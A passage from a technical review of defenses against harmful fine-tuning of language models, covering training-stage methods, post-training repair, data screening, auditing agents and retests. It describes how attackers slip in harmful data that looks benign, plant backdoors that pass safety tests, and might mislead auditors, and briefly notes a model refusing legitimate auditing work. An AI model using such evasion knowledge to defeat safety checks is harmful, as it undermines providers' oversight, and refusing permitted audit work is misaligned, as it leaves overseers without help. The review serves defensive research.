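The Antibody trial used separate harmful examples for safety training, attack and testing, which makes it fairer than some earlier trials whose datasets overlapped. The gain in accuracy comes from the first stage and doesn't extend to every task. On open-ended instructions, the model did slightly worse on the task with Antibody than with no defense (58.1% against 61.4%). Antibody was also much less safe than Lisa on these instructions, with 24.2% harmful answers against 11.4%.

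The scoring rule gives low scores to harmful requests and also to harmless ones that the model wrongly refuses. This should help against the attack in *Safety Offset Learning*, which used such harmless requests. But if an honest customer wanted to reduce needless refusals, those examples would teach the model very little. The rule also needs a written answer to score, so it doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

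The Bayesian data scheduler, from 2025, replaces this fixed rule with an estimate of how likely each example is to be safe, and adjusts the example's influence on training accordingly. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it doesn't need to simulate an attack, so the provider doesn't have to guess what one would look like.

### Costs and benefits compared

The table gives results without each defense and then with it. The figures come from different models, tasks and attacks, so they can be compared only within a row. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

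| Method | What the provider needs | Extra cost | Harmful answers, harmful data | Harmful answers, benign data | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples mixed in | A few hundred refusals | Slightly more data | 17.6% → 16.8% | 2.4% → 1.6% | 84.3% → 84.3% |
| Lisa | A safety dataset | Steps spent on safety; a third more memory | 23.9% → 5.9% | 2.1% → 1.0% | 10.9% → 9.2% |
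| Constrained loss | The original model's predictions | Running the original model on the data | 88.9% → 4.6% | – | – |
| AsFT | Weights from before and after safety training | A penalty at each step | 17.6% → 4.0% | 2.4% → 1.6% | 84.3% → 84.3% |
| RefusalGuard | The original refusal directions | A penalty at each step | 70.5% → 0.9% | 36.0% → 3.5% | 81.0% → 79.3% (benign data) |
| PTST | Control of the system prompt in use | Almost none | – | – | – |
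| Antibody | Refusals, harmful examples and control of safety training | 77% more time per job; nearly six times as long for safety training | 23.9% → 1.2% | 2.1% → 1.0% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| SAFEHOLD | Eight harmful requests and a refusal | Eight extra texts at every step | 95.1% → 23.1% | – | – |

SAFEHOLD may require more compute than it appears to. Each step in the trial used one customer example, so SAFEHOLD increased the number of texts the model processed per step from one to nine.

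RefusalGuard has the clearest evidence of protecting models fine-tuned on benign data, because in the other benign-data trials the undefended models stayed almost entirely safe, which left little room for a defense to improve safety.

### Learning rate and length of training

Most of these defenses balance one pressure against another, and the balance depends on how long and how fast the model trains. Yang and colleagues kept the harmful share of the data at 10% and raised the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples, which meant five times as many training steps and harmful examples. With Lisa, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.6% to 24.8%, twice the undefended model's 12.4%. With AsFT, it stayed between 1.6% and 4.0%.

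Defenses that act only during safety training are at least as vulnerable. When Nguyen and colleagues made the same change in dataset size with a 20% harmful share, the share of harmful answers from a Booster model rose from 1.6% to 44.5%. Antibody held up better under longer training, and its share of harmful answers stayed below 10% as they increased the number of epochs from 10 to 100. But it failed at high learning rates, which they list as a limitation.

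One reason may be that Antibody identifies harmful examples with the same model it is training. If a few large steps weaken the model's refusals, harmful examples score higher, gain weight and weaken the refusals further. In the illustration above, if a harmful example's score rose from −3 to 2, its share of the batch's influence would rise from 0.2% to 25%. The simulated-step term guards against this, but it simulates only one small step.

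A hosted provider can set the learning rate and the number of epochs itself. This works for a service that offers customers few choices, but less well for one like Thinking Machines', where customers choose the learning rate, or for a customer whose task needs long training.

Another approach is to renew the protection at every training step, so that longer training adds more protection. With SAFEHOLD, the attack success rate fell from 36.3% after one pass over the harmful data to 23.1% after two, and it fell for every model on every test. This is encouraging, but Tian and colleagues stopped at two passes and used a single learning rate.

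Providers can also combine defenses from two stages. Nguyen and colleagues safety-trained models with Booster and then fine-tuned them with Lisa. Averaged over three tasks, 1.8% of answers from Llama 2 7B were harmful, close to Antibody's 1.3%. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the combination did better than Antibody, at 2.7% against 4.7%. Lisa did not lengthen a customer's job in their timings, so this combination of two older methods may be the better choice for many services.

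## Trials of methods that repair a model after fine-tuning

Post-fine-tuning repair works on the finished model, so it depends much less on how the customer's training went than earlier defenses do. It is also fast. The repair proposed in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) took about two and a half minutes, compared with 55 minutes for the safety training in the same experiment. Repair is difficult because it should remove the harmful behavior but keep the skill the customer paid for, and the same training run produced both.

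### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, which repairs a model by simple arithmetic on its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + k\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}})$$

The difference in brackets is the safety vector, and $k$ sets how much of it to add. Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained $\theta_{\text{unaligned}}$ by fine-tuning a copy of the chat model on harmful answers to 100 questions. They used this copy instead of the pretrained model, which differs from the chat model in general helpfulness as well as in safety.

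A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the first coordinate is skill at the customer's task and the second is safety. The aligned model is at (0, 4). The unaligned copy is at (2, 0), because learning to answer harmful questions also slightly improved its skill at the task. The safety vector is therefore (−2, 4). The customer's model is at (5, 1).

| $k$ | Task skill | Safety |
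|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |

At $k = 0.75$ the model is as safe as the original and keeps 70% of its new skill. Larger values remove more of that skill and would probably make a real model refuse harmless requests. If the unaligned copy had learned nothing relevant to the task, the vector would be (0, 4) and the repair would remove none of the new skill.

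Bhardwaj and colleagues found that RESTA barely reduced task performance. They used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B Chat separately on five harmless datasets, covering code, mathematics and everyday instructions in three languages. Unsafe answers to 550 harmful questions rose from 2% to an average of 34%, and RESTA with $k = 0.5$ brought them down to 13%. The average score on the five tasks fell from 47.7 to 47.0. The 100 questions used to derive the safety vector came from the same set of 550, which favors the method, but unsafe answers also fell on a separate set, from 18% to 6%. They did not test RESTA on a model trained with harmful data.

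*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse trade-off for RESTA. Training the same model on biomedical questions raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 72.6%, but RESTA then lowered it to 57.1%, erasing nearly all of the gain. The researchers had to build the safety vector from different harmful data because the original set was unavailable, which may account for some of the difference from the earlier result.

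### Changing only some layers

RESTA changes the whole model, including layers that fine-tuning may have left safe. Safe LoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, tests each layer first. For each weight matrix it computes

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|_F}$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. The two models can be the public chat and pretrained versions, so the method needs no training data. Multiplying the customer's update $\Delta W$ by $C$ emphasizes the part that lies in the directions in which the developer's own training changed that layer. The test is

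$$\cos(\Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W) < \tau$$

A low cosine means the update points mostly in other directions. Safe LoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$ in layers where the cosine is below the threshold $\tau$ and leaves the other layers unchanged.

Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its average harmfulness from 1.06 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Applying the change to every layer brought it back to 1.06. The score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, also returned almost exactly to its original value, so the method may have done little more than cancel the fine-tuning. Cancelling it would be fine for this attack, which taught no useful task. $C$ only approximates a projection, and it can shrink an update as well as turn it.

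A better test used a mixed dataset of 1,000 examples of summarizing conversations and 100 harmful examples. Changing 7 of the updated matrices, about 11%, reduced the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summary score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 50.7% to 49.8%, still far above the original model's 34%. Llama 3 8B needed changes to about 35% of the matrices.

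SafeMERGE uses the same test but a different remedy. The provider trains a second LoRA adapter on refusals, once, and blends it into the layers that fail:

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

Djuhera and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ at 0.7 to 0.8, so the customer's update still dominates. They compared the methods on models trained with harmless data. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers, then accuracy on the customer's task.

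| | Llama 2 7B, biomedical questions | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.0 / 55.2 | 11.3 / 73.8 | 14.2 / 54.6 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 12.5 / 72.6 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 22.1 / 77.0 |
| RESTA | 5.8 / 57.1 | 11.9 / 74.2 | 18.3 / 56.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 10.7 / 71.4 | 15.1 / 77.9 | 19.4 / 78.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 8.1 / 72.2 | 8.8 / 78.5 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

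SafeMERGE has the best balance in all three columns. Its margin is probably somewhat overstated, since Djuhera and colleagues picked the safe adapter by its score on the harmfulness tests they report. The cosine test of direction looks well founded. When they instead chose layers by how far the weights had moved, the Llama 3.1 model's mathematics accuracy dropped to 42.1% and it gave twice as many harmful answers as with the cosine test.

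### Removing or offsetting harmful weights

Antidote sets the weights that matter most for harmful answers to zero. It scores weight $j$ on a set $D$ of harmful examples:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \cdot \|X_j\|$$

where $X_j$ is the input that reaches the weight. A weight scores highly if it is large and harmful text feeds it strong signals. The stated default is to remove the top 20%, or 5% for mathematics.

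Huang and colleagues tested Antidote on a Llama 2 7B that they had safety-trained themselves and then fine-tuned to classify sentiment, using data that was 20% harmful. Harmful answers fell from 79.4% to 64.6%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. (Their separate comparison of different shares of harmful data lists the same figures under 10%.) Removing 25% of the weights lowered harmful answers only to 57.0% and cut accuracy to 80.1%. Antidote held up well against long training. On mathematics, harmful answers stayed between 61% and 67% whether the customer trained for one pass over the data or 40, while with Lisa they rose from 55% to 75%.

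Computing the scores on harmless data instead raised the average share of harmful answers by only 1.1 percentage points, so it's doubtful that the method finds specifically harmful weights. Much of the benefit may come from general damage to the fine-tuned model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, found more direct evidence of this. Adding purely random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights made it less harmful, but also worse at its task. Panacea looks for a more selective change. If $h(w)$ is the loss on harmful answers, the change of size $\rho$ that raises it fastest is

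$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}$$

At every step of the customer's training run, Panacea recalculates the perturbation $\varepsilon$ and steers the weights toward a point where adding $\varepsilon$ will most disrupt harmful answers. It adds $\varepsilon$ to the weights only when the run ends. The provider therefore has to control the training run, so Panacea lacks one of the main advantages of repairing a model after fine-tuning.

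On a safety-trained Llama 2 7B, with 10% harmful data among mathematics problems, harmful answers fell from 45.8% to 20.1% and accuracy went from 16.2% to 16.7%. Without the final addition the figure was 44.3%, so nearly all the benefit came from $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues also compared three methods on developers' own chat models, again giving harmful answers and then task accuracy:

| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2 7B |
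|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 47.2 / 20.0 | 54.4 / 77.0 | 28.9 / 67.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 46.8 / 20.5 | 56.8 / 76.3 | 29.9 / 67.5 |
| Antidote | 37.3 / 20.4 | 31.0 / 76.9 | 23.3 / 59.3 |
| Panacea | 35.7 / 17.2 | 15.6 / 80.3 | 19.8 / 66.1 |

Safe LoRA had almost no effect here, unlike in its own paper. This may be because a threshold that suits one training run can select too few layers in another, though that is a guess. Panacea did best, but more than a third of the Llama model's answers were still harmful.

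### A second round of safety training

The obvious alternative, briefly training the fine-tuned model on refusals, works surprisingly well. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained for ten passes on a single harmful request paired with a refusal.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Attack success: original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
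| 100 harmful examples | Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| 100 harmful examples | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics and 100 harmful examples | Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% |

In the last row, mathematics accuracy was 84.7% both before and after the repair. The method was also compared with Antidote on a Llama 2 chat model trained to write database queries. Antidote reduced the attack success rate from 15.4% to 10.8% but also lowered the task score from 99.4 to 92.5. Repair with the single refusal reduced the attack success rate to zero, left the task score at 99.4, and took about half as long as Antidote.

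The researchers chose their example from 256 candidates, and the choice matters. On Llama 2, a refusal about malware left attack success at 16.4%, while general refusals left it at 0.3% or less. Adding more refusals improved safety only slightly and made the models worse at their tasks. The main results don't include a test for needless refusals of harmless requests, the most likely side effect of repeating one refusal ten times. MT-Bench scores barely changed, so any such increase can't have been drastic.

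*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that a small number of safety examples can also repair a model after harmless fine-tuning. Ten brought attack success to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A fixed piece of text placed before the answer, with no change to the weights, cut one model's attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. Such small repairs probably work because fine-tuning leaves in place most of what the model needs to refuse harmful requests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It mapped how the loss varies around the weights of Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning, and the map changed by 1.5% for harmful content, compared with 20.4% for general text.

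Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, got less favorable results when they tried six training methods for both attack and repair, with hundreds of safety examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, generally restored the most safety but notably reduced Llama 3.1 8B's capability. Several kinds of further safety training made Gemma 2 9B less safe, although it had resisted most of the attacks. The researchers took their examples from existing collections, whose safe answers vary in form and may therefore teach refusal less efficiently than one carefully chosen example.

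### Reasoning models and larger models

Reasoning models are harder to repair without losing accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, a second round of safety training halved a reasoning model's accuracy, though later work with LoRA largely avoided the damage. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a safe version of a released reasoning model is easy to find, and instead uses that version's internal activity as the target for the repair.

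The best evidence that repair works across model sizes comes from Zhang, He and colleagues, who repaired Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in no more than ten passes. They also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten safety examples because the service accepts no fewer. Attack success fell from 12.4% to zero. However, GPT-4.1 had been fine-tuned on harmless data, so this result doesn't show that the method would reverse a deliberate attack on a commercial model.

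### Attacks on repaired models

Most of these trials test only whether the repaired model refuses a list of plain harmful requests. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also reports a test in which the repaired model was given the opening words of a harmful answer. The model continued the answer 44.5% of the time, which was still less often than with earlier defenses such as Vaccine.

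Zhang, Li and colleagues alternated harmful fine-tuning and repair over several rounds. Both became harder as the rounds went on, and the model's capability declined. These effects offer limited protection, because an attacker who has the original weights can start again from a fresh copy.

An attacker might also anticipate the repair. Zhang, He and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the exact request in their repair example and had trained the model to answer it harmfully. The repair still reduced Llama 3 8B's measured harmfulness to zero. They leave attackers who adapt in other ways to future work, and Hsu and colleagues concede that such an attacker might get around Safe LoRA.

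### What repair needs and where it fails

Every method needs something from outside the fine-tuned model. Safe LoRA needs the weights from before and after the developer's alignment training, and SafeMERGE needs those plus some refusals. RESTA needs the aligned model and harmful examples. The Antidote trials used 2,000 harmful examples, and the Panacea trials used 1,000. A provider that hosts fine-tuning has all of this. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model of uncertain origin may not have a trusted earlier copy, so a short round of safety training is their most practical choice.

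Repair may also miss a backdoor, since a backdoored model can look safe in tests without the trigger, both before and after the repair. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a patch for fine-tuned open-weight models, targets general loss of safety and treats backdoor repair as a separate line of work. Li and colleagues found more broadly that defenses designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. In one encouraging exception, Zhang, He and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a backdoor, and their single refusal cut attack success with the trigger from 92.7% to zero, although 10.6% of attacks on Qwen and 18.2% on Mistral still worked. They could check this because they knew the trigger, but a provider that doesn't know it can't tell whether a repair has removed the backdoor.

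*HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and runs a small classifier beside the model to detect harmful requests and have them refused. It reduced the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%, while task accuracy changed by no more than 1% on average. Like every other repair, it can't be imposed on someone who holds the weights. Even if a website that distributes models repaired each upload before publishing it, the uploader would still have the unrepaired version.

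## Screening and auditing in hosted services

Before anyone can use a harmful model, the provider of a hosted service can also turn the customer away, remove examples from the uploaded data, reject the job, or train the model and then decline to release it.

### The path of a fine-tuning job

The provider first decides who may fine-tune. In 2024, for example, OpenAI limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners. The provider then screens the uploaded data, usually with a moderation model, a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless. OpenAI and Amazon were doing this when FAR.AI tested their services, but Google was not.

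After training, the provider can test the new model before the customer gets access. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites documentation of such tests from OpenAI and from Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Finally, the provider can monitor requests and answers while the model is in use. Outsiders know least about this step and have had to guess at it from failed attacks.

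### Screening by classifier

Huang and colleagues measured the error rates of one moderation model, released with the BeaverTails dataset. It missed 7.71% of harmful examples and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 92 | 8 |
| 9,900 harmless examples | 360 | 9,540 |

If the provider removes whatever the classifier flags, the harmful share falls from 1% to less than 0.1%. The customer loses 360 good examples, and only about one flagged example in five is harmful. That loss may be acceptable if the customer included the harmful examples by accident. Filtering works badly against someone who uploads 10,000 harmful examples, because about 771 would pass and the remaining dataset would be entirely harmful. The provider therefore also needs a rule for rejecting whole jobs.

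The strictest rule rejects a job after a single flag. For a harmless upload of 100 examples, the chance of rejection would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0364)^{100} \approx 97.5\%$$

so almost no honest customer could use the service. This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A classifier that misreads one question about poisons will tend to misread similar ones, so a toxicology dataset might collect dozens of flags while a set of cooking questions collects none. Fewer harmless jobs would then fail overall, but the same kinds of customer would fail again and again.

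A more lenient rule counts the flags in an upload. With independent errors, a harmless upload of 10,000 examples would get about 364 flags, give or take 19, while the upload in the table would get about 453. A provider that knows the normal flag rate for that kind of data can easily see the difference, but in practice the rate varies a great deal. When Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on HelpSteer, a public collection of helpful answers, it flagged 10.75% of the examples, including a general reflection on death. They also made a version of this dataset in which 1% of the examples came from an attack, and the tool flagged none of the attack examples.

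### Judging examples by what happens inside the model

A moderation model examines the text of a training example, but the provider wants to know how training on that example will affect the customer's model. Several methods try to predict this using the model that the customer wants to train.

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, introduced SAFT, which uses the model's activations on each example. It subtracts the average activation of the whole dataset and finds the direction $v$ along which the examples differ most. The score of example $i$, with centered activation $z_i$, is

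$$s_i = (z_i \cdot v)^2$$

and SAFT removes examples that score above a threshold. The idea is that harmful examples are unusual and so lie far out along $v$. The threshold comes from 100 labeled examples.

Choi and colleagues tested SAFT on 3,000 examples from BeaverTails, 900 of them harmful. It flagged 982, of which 530 were harmful, so it missed 41% of the harmful examples and discarded 22% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.69; guessing gives 0.5. The moderation model that Huang and colleagues measured had much lower error rates, though it was trained on far more labeled data.

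Even this weak filter reduced harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat from 40.9% to 29.6%, compared with 37.5% after removing the same number of examples at random. Removing every example labeled harmful left 32.0% of answers harmful, slightly more than with SAFT. Choi and colleagues conclude that some examples labeled harmless do damage and that SAFT catches them. The difference is small and may be partly due to chance, but their explanation fits the earlier experiments with harmless data.

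The weak point is the assumption that examples differ mainly in harmfulness. In a dataset that mixes several languages or tasks, $v$ could easily separate those instead.

#### SEAL

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, rank examples by their effect on training. SEAL gives each of the customer's $N$ examples a weight $\sigma_i$ and looks for weights such that a model trained on the weighted data still does well on a separate set of $M$ safe examples:

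$$\min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta^*; z^{\text{safe}}_j), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i \, \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual training loss on an example. Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every set of weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model side by side, one on the safe data and the customer's data together and the other on the customer's data alone. If the first copy fits an example much worse than the second, the example conflicts with the safe data and SEAL lowers its weight. The provider then trains on the top-ranked examples. The main experiments used a version that takes less compute and trains only the first copy.

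Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples and used SEAL to select the best 80%. In 69.3% of comparisons on harmful requests, GPT-4 rated the answers of the resulting Llama 3 8B model above those of a model trained on all the data. For a model trained on a random 80%, the figure against the same baseline was 56.3%. These percentages only compare pairs of models, so they don't measure how many unsafe examples SEAL removed or how often the final model still gave harmful answers.

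SEAL requires a lot of computing time for a hosted service. It learns one number for each example, so the provider has to repeat the learning for every new dataset. In one trial, ranking the data with a small model took 14 hours, while ordinary training on the full dataset took 16. Training on only the top fifth of the ranking reduced the total, including ranking, to 17 hours. However, training on a random fifth improved safety just as much, probably because any model trained on so little data changes less. When the fine-tuning data was harmless, SEAL did no better than random selection in tests with harmful requests.

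#### GradShield

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, use a more direct measure of an example's effect. They first define a safety score $S$ for the original model, using a single harmful request. It is how strongly the model favors "I", the usual start of a refusal, over "Sure" as the first word of its answer. One training step on example $x$ changes this score by about

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla S$$

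where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the loss. GradShield scores each example by the product $\nabla L(x) \cdot \nabla S$, after any adjustment that the training program makes to the gradient. A high score means that training on the example pushes the model toward complying.

Hu and colleagues prove that the average of this product over the training run approximates how much safer the final model would be without the example. The error grows with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. To save time, GradShield computes the product only at the original weights, a shortcut the proof doesn't cover.

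With GradShield, the provider first trains on all the data and tests the result. If the model passes, the process ends there, so it adds almost no overhead for an honest customer. If the model fails, GradShield scores the examples, picks a threshold from the spread of the scores, removes the examples above it, and trains a fresh copy on the rest. It can repeat this with a new threshold, and it rejects the job if no threshold gives a model that is both safe and useful. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training.

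Hu and colleagues compared several filters on Llama 3.1 8B. Each time, they trained the model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 examples from one of three other sources. The table gives attack success rates.

| Source of the other 100 examples | No filter | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard | SEAL | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answers | 98% | 75% | 7% | 98% | 1% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 16% | 21% | 11% | 15% | 6% |
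| Obedience examples | 75% | 29% | 53% | – | 1% |

Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, was nearly as good as GradShield at filtering openly harmful answers, but much worse at filtering the obedience examples, which are like those Qi and colleagues used and contain no harmful text. In every case, OpenAI's tool let through enough examples to leave the model unsafe. Models fine-tuned on data filtered by GradShield summarized dialogues as well as those fine-tuned on unfiltered data.

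These results are for the finished model. Hu and colleagues don't report what share of harmful examples GradShield caught, so its accuracy can't be compared directly with SAFT's. GradShield is also less effective when most of the data is harmful. One round of filtering reduced attack success to 2% with 30% harmful data, but attack success was still 45% with 70% harmful data and 95% with 90%. A second round lowered the last two figures to 0% and 25%.

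GradShield acts only when the trained model fails a safety test, so it relies on the test being right. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and exclude backdoors and other attacks designed to pass such tests.

#### Risk scores from changes to the weights

The risk score by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, which separated the damaging and harmless parts of Dolly so clearly, works in a similar way. It reuses their danger and safety directions, which point toward models trained on harmful data and on safety preferences. For each example, they compute the change $\Delta W_m$ that one training step would make to each weight matrix $m$, and compare it with both directions:

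$$r = \sum_m \left[ \cos(\Delta W_m, V_m^{\text{danger}}) - \cos(\Delta W_m, V_m^{\text{safe}}) \right]$$

If the change to a matrix has a cosine of 0.3 with the danger direction and −0.1 with the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.4 to the score. Using cosines removes the effect of the change's size, which matters because examples with short answers produce large changes but are not always more harmful. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues left out this correction, the difference in attack success between the riskiest and safest subsets fell from 69 percentage points to 13.

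When each dataset was divided into five subsets, harm fell steadily from the riskiest subset to the safest in 10 of 12 trials. The ranking also held for larger models. With scores computed on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success rates on the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 28.9% for the riskiest subset to 2.0% for the safest, so a provider could do the scoring on a smaller, cheaper model.

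Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ranked the examples with a simpler method, a reward model that scores the safety of the text itself. The difference between the riskiest and safest subsets averaged 43.8 points, close to the 49.9 for their own method, although the reward model ordered the middle subsets poorly. The wording of nominally harmless examples apparently contains a good deal of information about their risk.

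A provider that ranks training examples by risk must still decide how many to remove. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 57% after training on the second-riskiest fifth of Dolly and 37% after training on the middle fifth. Removing only the riskiest fifth would not have made the dataset safe, and removing the riskiest three fifths would have left the customer with two fifths of the data.

### The limit of judging examples one at a time

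Researchers have built harmful training sets in which no single example looks harmful, so a better moderation model can't catch them by checking each example separately. Gradient-based scores catch some of these sets, as GradShield did with the obedience examples. But these scores measure each example against the original model, and can miss harm that appears only when the model trains on many examples together or when a user later prompts it in a particular way. A provider therefore has to examine the whole dataset and the fine-tuned model.

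Testing the trained model with a standard list of harmful requests isn't enough either. Egler and colleagues found that several attacked models looked fairly safe on such a list and gave harmful answers only when the tester followed a pattern from the training data. A tester without that data would have little idea what to try.

### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that can read the training data and query both the original model and the fine-tuned one. For example, it might find an odd instruction that recurs in the data, send both models a harmful request with that instruction attached, and compare the answers. It also has tools to run a list of 330 harmful requests, adapt that list to a suspected attack, get a summary of the whole dataset, and execute code. The agent can use its tools in any order and finishes by giving a risk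 score from 0 to 10.

For their test set, Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 GPT models through OpenAI's service, eight with published attacks and five on harmless data. The service's checks did not stop the attacks. With each set of tools, the researchers audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of attacked models that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates on the harmless models.

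| Tools | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with the standard list of requests | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and an adapted list of requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with a data summary and code as well | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

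The agent had a detection rate of 56.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that setting, it caught each of the eight attacks at least once and often explained correctly how the attack worked. It did worst on a dataset that contained no visible hint of its purpose. The summary tool enabled detection when a few bad examples were mixed with many good ones, since an agent that reads examples one by one may never reach the bad ones.

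The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single false alarm. With 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false-alarm rate allows one false alarm, and if none is allowed, the same tools detect only 6.2% of attacks. Egler and colleagues also chose this set of tools as the best of nine after comparing them on the same 13 models. The audits covered only five harmless datasets, and even if they were all independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The benefit of adapting the list of requests also depends on how many false alarms the provider accepts. For an agent that could already read the data and question both models, an adapted list detected far more attacks than the standard one when no false alarms were allowed, somewhat more at 1%, and no more at 5%.

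Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The agent gave high scores to a model trained on Kashmiri text, which occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and to one trained on insecure code for teaching purposes. A provider might want to know about these cases, but it shouldn't treat the customers as attackers. The agent also mistakenly flagged a dataset linking proteins to diseases as false medical information.

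If attacks are rare, most alarms would be false even at a 1% false-positive rate. For example, if one job in 1,000 is malicious, then among 100,000 jobs the agent would flag about 56 of the 100 attacks and 999 harmless jobs, so about one alarm in 19 would be real. An alarm could reasonably trigger a closer review, but automatic rejection would mainly affect honest customers.

Repeating the audit detects more attacks. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of the same model and passed the reports to a lead agent, which investigated further and gave the final score. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question both models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with those tools cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average training job cost $120, so ten audits and a lead agent would still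 cost much less than the training.

The choice of auditing model also affects the results. With the two basic tools, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Egler and colleagues did not use Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material an auditor has to examine. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so a current one might detect more attacks if it does not refuse the task.

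An attacker can also prepare for the audit. Egler and colleagues failed to distract the auditing agent with misleading training data, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed. They tested the agent only on jobs that trained a model on example answers. In a reinforcement learning job, the agent would have to rely more on questioning the trained model.

An attacker whose model passes the audit still has to send requests to the provider's servers, where the provider can check each request and answer. Checking answers individually has the same weaknesses as screening training examples individually. At the 3.64% error rate that Huang and colleagues measured, a filter would block about one harmless answer in 27, and it would miss harm that isn't recognizable from the text. But the provider also sees how a customer uses the model over weeks, and can withdraw the model if a pattern of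 misuse appears. Egler and colleagues expect such monitoring to improve on their results but leave it to future work.

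## Retests of published defenses by stronger attackers

A hosted provider can change its checks after an attack gets through, but the developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies that people have already downloaded. Zloczower and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in which the defender commits first, and the attacker then sees the released weights and decides how long to train. A developer therefore can't win by training the defense for longer. The attacker also chooses the data and the training method, may have read the paper describing the defense, and can try again after a failure.

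Most tests of alignment-stage defenses gave the attacker few options and stopped each attack after a set time. Three teams have since retested published defenses against attackers who could make small changes to the attack, train for longer, or skip training.

### How a defense can fail late

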